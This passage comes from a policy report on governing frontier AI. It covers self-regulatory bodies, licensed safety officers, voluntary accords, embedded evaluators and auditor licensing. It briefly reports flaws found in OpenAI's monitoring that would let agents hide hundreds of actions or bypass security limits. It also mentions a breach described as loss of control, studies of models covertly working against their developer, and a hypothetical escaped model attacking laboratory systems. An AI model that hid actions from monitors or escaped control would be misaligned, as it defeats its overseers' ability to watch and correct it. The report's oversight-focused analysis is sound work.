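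Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the bill's threshold for government action and the exclusion of other harms, such as fraud. In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Anthropic replied that the bill would let the government block dangerous models and would require testing, public reports and independent evaluation. It has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

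Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concedes that Congress could give an agency every advantage he claims for an SRO, including industry funding, quick rules and high pay, but argues that it never does. This is too strong, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets pay outside the ordinary civil service scale. But its salaries are far below those of AI researchers, and it has to follow the usual rulemaking procedures. The practical advantage of an SRO is therefore narrower than he suggests, and is mainly very high pay and faster rulemaking.

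#### Would an SRO displace public regulation?

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), former Treasury official Graham Steele accepts self-regulation only as "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". He warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that FINRA enforces laws Congress has passed over nearly a century, as well as its own rules. There is no equivalent body of federal AI law, so an AI SRO would have to create many of the substantive requirements itself, and its members would help to write them.

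Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, fears that a private body would forestall legislation. In *Slippery slop*, she points to the self-governance measures that Meta began around 2018, which she thinks served mainly to ward off government scrutiny while the company hid evidence of harm to children.

Proponents reply that the government would keep final authority. Thomas would let the supervising agency write rules if the SRO failed to, and Google says a FARO would complement the national security agencies' early access to some models. These answers are reasonable for a body that Congress creates with a supervisor in place, but much weaker for the voluntary stage that Hassabis proposes, when companies could cite their membership as a reason to delay a law.

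*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a way to limit that danger. ARI would leave all state AI laws in force until a federal system met minimum conditions. Government would have to set the final standards, models would have to pass open and substantive evaluation, and officials would need a clear procedure for stopping a deployment. Developers could advise on the rules but not write them alone. A supervised SRO could meet these conditions if the supervisor used its powers, but ARI would have government do the checking at first because it thinks a private market for such work will take time to develop.

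### Thomas's design in detail

The July version of Thomas's proposal is the most detailed, and it changes parts of his April plan. Most arguments about the FINRA model concern choices he makes in the July version.

#### Who has to join

Membership would at first cover any company with a model trained using 10²⁶ or more floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Only a handful of models on the market exceed this threshold. It is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of computation used in training, and what matters is what the model can do. A company might reach a dangerous capability with a smaller but more efficient model, or keep several models just below the threshold. The supervisor could therefore designate companies case by case if they were plainly structured to avoid the rules, and it would later replace the threshold with a test of capability.

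Under Thomas's proposal, the supervisor would control the threshold because members could set it low to burden a smaller rival or high to escape the rules themselves. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, while Google would let either a government institute or the FARO choose them. Thomas's arrangement is the safest of the three against capture.

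Start-ups may still fear the cost of complying. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* notes that the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams for a heavy certification process. Thomas answers that frontier models cost billions of dollars in computing, so the extra expense would be small. This is convincing for companies that train such models from scratch, but less so if a future capability test also covers cheaper models.

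#### Who sits on the board

In April he proposed giving every member company a seat on the board. In July he proposed instead that members elect a limited number of industry governors, so that no company would be guaranteed its own vote. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

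A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. The supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants governors who have the industry's respect and the temperament of an activist investor. But the procedure lets the developers keep out anyone they expect to be too demanding. An independent majority is worth less if the companies have approved all its members. A better rule might let the industry governors object, with reasons, to a limited number of candidates and let the independent governors make the final choice.

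*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, is a broader critique of FINRA-style proposals by three specialists, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom had held senior AI posts in government. They warn of "composition drift", in which the interests of public governors gradually shift and the board loses sight of the public's priorities. They think that a board's make-up has never secured independence on its own. They would instead have one organisation define what counts as safe, another maintain shared testing equipment, and others with a public-interest record evaluate the models.

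#### Who writes the rules

An SRO's easiest course is to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. To prevent this, Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. This combines the powers of two existing regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the power grid's SRO to propose a standard but cannot punish it for a poor proposal, while the SEC can add to or delete an SRO's rules. Developers would then have a reason to act promptly, since they would rather draft a rule themselves than have the supervisor write it.

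The threat is credible only if the supervisor has enough expertise to write a sound rule itself. If the supervisor relied on the SRO for all its technical knowledge, members could wait out the deadline and then criticise whatever rule it produced. This is a reason to doubt that the SEC would be a suitable supervisor, since it has long experience with SROs but cannot test models for biological or cyber risks. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee SROs, but the power-grid example contradicts this, and Congress could choose another agency.

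In April Thomas wanted a new agency that would leave CAISI's existing role unchanged, but by July he wanted to build the supervisor from CAISI's testing staff and keep it in the Commerce Department, which is close to OpenAI's position. He admits that Commerce leans towards industry, but he thinks any agency will now follow the politics of the president, who can remove its leaders at will.

#### Whether the Constitution allows it

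Thomas puts so much weight on a private board because it would be independent of that presidential power, but this independence also opens his design to legal attack. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause, because people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed through the constitutional process and answerable to the president. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made this argument in a brief in a current case against the SEC.

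Courts have so far narrowed FINRA's powers without abolishing it. In 2024 a federal appeals court found, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. An AI body would probably face the same limit if it tried to ban a developer or a model. Congress would have to decide what happened during the review, because a model that stayed on sale for months could do the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

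The Cato Institute argues that strict government control of an SRO would satisfy the courts but bring back the delays an SRO is supposed to avoid. It instead proposes several private evaluation bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject, with CAISI setting a common minimum. The government would still decide whether to punish a company or stop a release. This is legally safer, but risks often involve more than one agency's subject. If a model escaped its developer and then attacked a laboratory's computers, at least two bodies would be involved, and each might take responsibility for only part of the problem.

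If Congress does nothing, Thomas thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. CAISI would approve the group's testing guidelines, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed them. Developers with large federal contracts would have a strong reason to comply, while a company that sold mainly to consumers could ignore the arrangement.

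#### Who pays, and what the staff earn

A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set minimum and maximum rates for the levy, and the supervisor would approve the budget. For every $100 billion spent on computing, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, which is close to INPO's annual budget and more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue.

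Under a levy on cloud providers, a developer could not withdraw its contribution after a bad test result, as it could from a voluntary fund. The levy would also raise money from foreign and open-weight models run on American computers. (Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so others can run and alter the models.) But the levy would do less to dilute developers' influence than Thomas suggests, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop models. The law would also have to count computing that a developer supplies to itself, or companies could reduce their payments by building their own data centres.

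Nguyen and colleagues oppose any industry funding of standard-setting. They compare it to bond issuers paying credit-rating agencies for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A compulsory levy removes the worst of that problem, since a developer cannot choose a more lenient regulator or threaten to stop paying. It does not fully resolve their objection, because the regulator would still depend on the industry's growth. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, under agreements that also guaranteed evaluators access to unreleased models.

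Most of the money would go on staff. Full-time employees would answer to the board, and developers would lend specialists to the committees that draft rules. Thomas takes about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer, so 100 of them would cost nearly as much as INPO's entire operation. Civil service pay could not match that salary, but the SRO would be hiring from a very small group. The estimate made for Mint is that four leading developers have fewer than 400 full-time safety staff in total, so recruiting 100 of them would weaken the teams the regulator is supposed to strengthen. The SRO would also need to train newcomers.

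#### Foreign and open-weight models

Hassabis wants the same standards for every frontier model but does not say how an American body could make Chinese developers submit their models. Thomas would place the duty on companies in the United States, where cloud hosts and other suppliers could offer a foreign model only if the SRO had certified the American version. Foreign developers would have no vote, and their staff could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests.

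For open-weight models, the supervisor could keep a register of versions it had tested at public expense. A company that used one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards or added dangerous capabilities. This might work for a bank or a hospital, which has assets to lose and lawyers. It would do little to stop a criminal who downloads a model and runs it privately, because nobody can recall the copies. He expects the rules to cover business use much better than individual use, and thinks the lasting solution is for countries to agree to test their own developers and accept each other's results.

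### Licensed safety officers

Most of these provisions would build expertise at the regulator, but one part of Thomas's design aims to keep expertise inside the developers. Each company would designate safety officers, who would together form a permanent industry-wide committee. He takes the idea from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the SRO for the power grid, where a committee of industry technical experts can raise an emerging risk directly with the board.

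An officer who signs off a required evaluation might also need a licence from the SRO. The licence would make the officer personally accountable and would remain valid if they changed employer. The SRO would act as a professional body for safety staff, like those for actuaries and lawyers. The other proposals have nothing comparable, though Hassabis would encourage developers to vet key personnel and give safety research enough resources.

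#### Authority

Suppose a safety officer thinks a model gives too much help with dangerous virus experiments, but her manager wants to release it. Without a licensing rule, the manager may overrule her. If the self-regulatory organisation's rules require a licensed officer's signature, the company cannot lawfully release the model until one signs. She also has a better reason to refuse, because giving a false assurance could end her career, whereas if she refuses, she keeps a licence that a rival company would recognise.

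A safety officer's power to refuse approval is effective only if the rules stop the company from getting around it. A required signature would have helped the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch only if their managers could not have signed instead. A developer might likewise ask a more agreeable officer to approve the model, or dismiss the first one and cite another reason. The proposal does not address these cases. At a minimum, the rules would need to require the company to report every refusal to the SRO before anyone else could sign, and to tell the SRO why any safety officer had left.

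Companies would still pay their licensed safety officers, just as Boeing paid the employees who did safety analysis for the FAA. Officers would be more independent if the self-regulatory organisation had to hear their side before a company removed them, and if a panel with a majority of outsiders decided who kept a licence. The board that accredits nuclear training also has a majority of outsiders.

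FINRA is only a partial precedent. It registers individuals and can bar them, which shows that a private body can license people on a very large scale. But barring people mainly protects customers from dishonest brokers, and does little to protect an honest employee from a superior.

Personal accountability could also make the officer a scapegoat. After an accident, executives could point to the officer's signature and say they had relied on an expert. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a rival plan that spreads responsibility more fairly. Each developer would have an independent chief safety officer reporting to its board, and executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury. Jayapal's plan is still a framework rather than a bill, and it has no cross-company committee. The two ideas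 would work well together, because the executive controls the release date and the safety officer understands the tests.

#### Memory and skill

The committee would help most by preserving institutional memory. An officer could tell members from other companies about a test that managers had cut short or an objection they had overruled. The Forum's information-sharing agreement may not cover such events. If the officer later left, the other members would still know what had happened. For this to work, Congress would have to exempt the discussions from antitrust law, and members would have to agree which trade secrets they could withhold. The committee would also need power to follow up on warnings. INPO's inspectors ask every plant what it did about an important warning, but Thomas gives his committee only a direct line to the board.

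The licence itself is less certain to preserve skill. Actuaries sit examinations in mathematics that has been stable for decades, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that models soon outgrow the benchmarks. A written examination would be out of date within a year or two, and might reward people who know the procedures over those who notice when a procedure has stopped working. It would be better to license people based on supervised work, including evaluations at a company other than their own, and to renew the licence at short intervals. The outside evaluations would also spread tacit knowledge between companies.

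Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession outside the developers as well. They suggest scholarships in return for public service, stable careers, and conflict-of-interest rules that would stop evaluators from treating the job as a step towards one at a developer. These rules would conflict with a licence meant to stay valid when its holder changes employers. People who move from a developer to an outside evaluator bring valuable experience, but if they later move back, they may have gone easy on their future employer. A waiting period before someone could evaluate a former employer, or join a developer they had recently evaluated, would reduce the conflict without closing off either career.

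Thomas expects perhaps a dozen member companies, so a committee of four officers from each would have fewer than 50 people at first. They would know each other well, which could give an isolated officer the confidence to refuse to sign. But they might also come to accept the same warning signs as normal, since they would all work for competing AI companies. A few members from nuclear power or aviation would bring different habits and have no stake in an AI launch. The developers could set up such a committee now through the Frontier Model Forum, but only a binding rule could make a release depend on an officer's signature.

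## The developers' own standards body, the White House accord and embedded evaluators

The FINRA-style proposals all relied on the government to back the new regulator, at least eventually. In the autumn of 2026, without that backing, the largest developers planned their own standards body, signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

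### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It traced the idea to Hassabis's July proposal. Nearly everything else known about the plan comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

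According to those people, the three companies had been talking for some time. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the discussions began before 12 September, when Dario Amodei publicly called on developers to coordinate their testing and auditing. Later that month The Information reported that the companies had decided to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

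The companies had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to follow-up reports, the body would set standards for pre-release tests and safety incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. As of early December, there were no reliable reports that it had launched.

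Nobody has said how the Standards Authority would enforce its rules. Without a supervisor, its harshest penalty would probably be expulsion, which did little to discipline chemical companies. Certification might give it more influence. If insurers or large customers insisted on a report from a certified auditor, a developer that failed its audit could lose business. Similarly, INPO's grades matter to nuclear operators because an insurer reads them. No insurer or customer is known to have demanded such a report from an AI developer.

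It is also unclear who else could join and on what terms. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting those companies write them. The danger he describes is real, since three large companies could agree on tests that a smaller rival cannot afford. Thomas's design dealt with this by letting the supervisor decide which companies the rules covered, but the Standards Authority would have no supervisor.

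Whether the new body would strengthen safety expertise depends largely on how it recruits. In his July essay, Hassabis wrote that such a body would need substantial funding to attract "world-class technical talent". Much of that talent already works on safety at the developers. They would lose less expertise if the body borrowed staff for a year or two, as INPO does, than if it hired them permanently. Requiring members to report their failures could also preserve knowledge of what went wrong. The Frontier Model Forum already lets them report voluntarily.

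### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It therefore covers xAI, which has stayed outside the Frontier Model Forum. Forum members Microsoft and Amazon did not sign that day.

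Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sets out the four duties. Each company must have "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave. It must empower an internal team to put the controls in place, and hire an outside auditor to check that it has met these two duties. An independent committee of its board must oversee the team and assess the auditor's reports. The company can choose any auditor, and the auditor doesn't need a government licence.

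On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. The White House's statement, which The Standard reported, gives two deadlines:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It is also to announce a process for introducing the controls, including monitoring to ensure that models do not reach digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
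- **By 31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet and review compliance.

The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have to settle the standards. At first, they may be able to confirm little more than that a team and a process exist, which is roughly what the chemical industry's auditors checked. The board would learn more from an AI audit if the auditor also tested the controls, for example by checking whether the monitoring catches a model that tries to leave its test environment.

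The accord has little legal force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's report on the new dates, which called the accord "nonbinding". The Cato Institute sees one possible route to enforcement, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punishes a company for breaking promises it made in public. But the FTC usually argues that a broken promise deceived people, which is hard to prove when the promise is vague. It could easily prove that a company had hired no auditor, but it would find it much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust" or that it had never "aimed" to hold a meeting.

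Cato Institute also notes that the accord does not settle when the government may intervene, or with what powers. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic's two models stayed offline for 18 days after the June export controls because the company could not check its users' nationality. Signing the accord gives a company no assurance against another such shutdown.

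The accord does more than the other arrangements in this section to keep expertise inside developers. It calls for a named team overseen by a board committee, which could let safety staff bypass a manager who has a launch date to meet. But a company could also comply by renaming an existing group. The important questions are whether the team's leader can speak to the committee alone and whether the team has ever delayed a release.

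### The Paris call

In November a different group of companies and governments signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the companies agreed to some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings of danger, and to shut systems down when something goes wrong. Signatories are also to disclose their frontier models' capabilities and risks and to follow common technical standards.

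| | Standards Authority | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Ten, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere |
| **Governments** | None | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway |
| **Main content** | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Internal controls, a team, an auditor and a board committee | Testing, warnings, disclosure and shutdown |
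| **Enforcement** | Not announced | None directly; the FTC might act on broken promises | Not explained |
| **Status in early December** | Planned | First deadlines at the end of December | Open to more signatories |

The most important non-signatories are the governments of the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Google and Meta also did not sign. Cohere signed two months after its chief executive complained about a cartel. Its signing is consistent with his stated objection, because governments and smaller developers helped make this promise.

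The promise to shut systems down is the most demanding of the commitments. It would be stronger if someone other than the developer decided when a problem was serious enough to require a shutdown. The Paris call does not employ or train anyone, so it will affect expertise only if outside testers use it to gain access they would not otherwise have.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside a developer and can study how the company trains, uses and monitors its models. Most earlier evaluations were narrower. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* explains that since GPT-4 the company has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. Before GPT-5's launch, for example, outside groups tested the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks.

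Tests like these can miss dangers that arise before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that the risks also depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. For instance, a company may give a new model access to its own computer systems months before releasing it to the public. An outside tester who sees only the finished product would not know what permissions the model had or whether anyone was monitoring it.

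METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried a broader approach. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which included confidential details only with the companies' approval. The exercise assessed companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated regularly, so assessments need not be tied to model launches.

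#### What the Hugging Face breach changed

A United Nations scientific panel called the July breach of Hugging Face "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" that people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update. OpenAI let METR investigate while the evidence was still fresh, and METR published a report in August, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, also tried out embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building.

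Two researchers found several new flaws in three weeks. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security limits and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed.

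#### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. Six days later more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter on how to make such promises credible. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who now runs an institute that works on evaluation.

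The letter asked that evaluators have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. Under its proposal, evaluators would keep editorial control and be able to speak directly to the company's board. They would be free to publish their findings and evidence, apart from temporary redactions for reasons such as security and privacy. A developer would not own an evaluator or have other significant business with it. The letter also asked that evaluators who reach unwelcome conclusions keep their funding and be protected from retaliatory lawsuits.

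GovAI recommended that developers start immediately and cover at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and alignment. It wanted continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

#### What OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access" to some of the internal resources its researchers use, depending on the task. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models.

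Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms that OpenAI and the assessors had published:

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with six people | Publication of evidence depends partly on OpenAI |
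| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful actions | Not given | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
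| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | Not given | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings |

OpenAI offered this voluntarily, and it is far more than outsiders could see a year earlier, but it is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

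Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. This makes it hard for evaluators to get the information they most need from staff. An employee who worries that managers cut a test short is unlikely to raise it if the company will learn about the conversation first. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more cautious.

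One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more. OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times, and a firm that visits several developers is an obvious risk. Supervised rooms and company devices reduce the risk of evaluators taking documents and code, but do less to stop them from passing on what they remember. This helps explain why OpenAI limits conversations, though the limits also keep tacit knowledge from reaching the evaluators.

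The right to publish has improved since the summer. Apollo will write two public reports and can describe how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing, which they could not learn from the October summary.

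OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator may struggle to tell whether a security reason is genuine. OpenAI's protocols have sections on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but decisions in disputes over withheld material would be easier to trust if someone outside the company made them.

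The four differ in how independent they are. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Apollo has done several joint studies with OpenAI, so it has useful experience of the company's methods but may not want to damage the relationship.

None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out, and this is the biggest gap in the assessments. METR had asked to study internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, but its first assessment covers a training run. An evaluator who studies only models could certify that they behave well while the company gradually relaxes the rules for handling them. Barkett and colleagues describe this kind of drift, and an outsider would need incident records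 and access to managers' decisions to detect it.

Altman had matched a promise from Anthropic, and by early December Amodei had published a second essay on the subject. According to thezvi, the essay lists five things AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has already taken towards them.

### Competition for the same experts

Embedded evaluation spreads some expertise beyond the developers. An evaluator learns how a company's own tests work and where they fail. Evaluators who visit several developers can also notice that one has solved a problem that another still has, though confidentiality may stop them from saying so.

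The numbers are small so far. Six people for four months amount to two years of one person's work. If each of the accord's six signatories hosted four permanent teams of that size, one per subject, they would need 144 evaluators, more than a third of the number of safety staff in the estimate for Mint.

The accord adds to the demand, since six companies are supposed to hire auditors by the same day. Large accounting firms could supply people who know how to audit controls, but few who can tell whether a test of a model measures what it should. The Standards Authority would need specialists too. Developers can usually pay more than non-profits, and the reported interest in Goodfire suggests they may try to buy an evaluator. As with a FINRA-style regulator, someone would have to train newcomers, and placing trainees on embedded teams would be a cheap way to start.

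### Quick starts and delayed laws

Voluntary arrangements have been fast. OpenAI signed agreements with its assessors nine weeks after Altman's pledge, and the accord's first deadlines fall about three months after the signing. The summer pilot led to repairs before lawmakers could have held a vote. By comparison, Australia's government announced binding rules for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them on 10 November, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without draft legislation, a starting date or a threshold for which companies the rules cover.

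Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, makes a different case for private oversight. He argues that developers already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator that the White House controls. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", so a regulator under his control might do little. But this argument supports a body independent of both the companies and the president, and the Standards Authority has not shown that it would be independent of both.

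Voluntary measures can also help legislators write later laws. Nobody yet knows which terms of access let evaluators find the most problems, so a statute written now might require the wrong terms. In their letter, the evaluators ask for its conditions to be codified and enforced, and METR and others have begun to use a standard, AEF-1, that a legislature could adopt later.

The argument against these voluntary promises is that companies and politicians may treat them as a reason not to legislate. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The draft executive order in Washington stalled before the companies decided to go ahead alone, so their plan did not cause that failure, but it may make a second attempt seem less urgent. Voluntary promises did not stop Australia from proposing "significant penalties" or California from suing OpenAI. ITPro reports that California's attorney general called the Hugging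 Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Amodei is also still asking for legislation, even though Anthropic has made promises of its own.

There is some evidence that a weak promise can displace a stronger one. In November OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, which calls for an auditor but not for employee-level access. As thezvi notes, its announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord could displace legislation in the same way, if a developer argued that meeting its terms made a stricter law unnecessary. An expiry date would make that argument harder to make, because the companies would have to renew their commitments in public and explain anything they dropped.

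## Private auditors licensed or required by law

The developers' planned Standards Authority would certify auditors without government backing. In 2026, California and Illinois decided instead that the state would write rules for private auditors, and developers could choose among several. California's two new laws do not require any developer to hire an auditor, but Illinois will require the largest developers to hire one every year from 2028.

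### Ball's plan for competing overseers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a more ambitious version of this idea. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI. He thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants several private bodies to try different approaches. His plan has five steps:

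1. A legislature lets a government commission license private bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the developers. The commission can license as many as it likes.
2. Each developer decides whether to join one of these bodies, and which. The body sets safety standards and audits the developer against them.
3. A developer that passes receives a certificate, which protects it from lawsuits for compensation when customers misuse its models. If a fraudster robbed someone with the help of a certified developer's model, the victim could sue the fraudster but not the developer. A developer that had been reckless or deceitful would have no such protection.
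4. The body can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops complying.
5. The commission reviews each body periodically, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

Ball proposes that the bodies oversee whole companies instead of single models, because developers now change their models almost weekly. The bodies could then also examine how developers use their models internally. He notes that developers risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, and that a private body could pass it between them. This would help keep past failures from being forgotten, but if there were several bodies, each would know only about its own clients' failures unless the commission made them share.

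The plan depends on how much developers value protection from lawsuits. Nobody knows how often courts would hold a developer liable for what its customers do, and a company that expects few such rulings has little reason to join. Careless developers have more to gain from joining than careful ones, the same adverse selection problem that Responsible Care had. Ball's bodies could turn careless companies away, which the chemical association did not do, but only if they were strict. If they were lenient, victims would lose their right to compensation and get little safety in return.

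### Would developers choose the easiest overseer?

If developers can choose their overseer, one that is easy to satisfy will attract clients. Ball acknowledges the danger of a "race to the bottom" and relies on the commission to prevent it. But the commission would have to notice that a body was lenient before an accident revealed it, which takes expertise that governments lack. It might also hesitate to revoke a lenient body's licence. If that body oversaw two of the five leading developers, both would presumably lose their certificates without having been proven at fault. That risk would at least give developers a reason to avoid a body with a poor reputation.

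Good evidence on this worry comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there and published it in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

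An AI auditor's leniency would be harder to detect, because a judgement about a company's safety practices is harder to repeat than a smoke reading. The remedy could still work if a state licensed several auditors, as Ball wants, and assigned them to companies at random. Auditors would no longer compete for clients, but they could still use different methods.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, but does not go as far as assigning auditors by lot. It calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw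 an auditor's accreditation.

### What California and Illinois enacted

California's SB 813 was initially similar to Ball's plan. Fathom sponsored the bill (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the version that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, the state attorney general would have designated private regulators for renewable three-year terms (BillTrack50, *CA SB813*, 2025). Certification might also have protected developers in court (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB813*, 2026).

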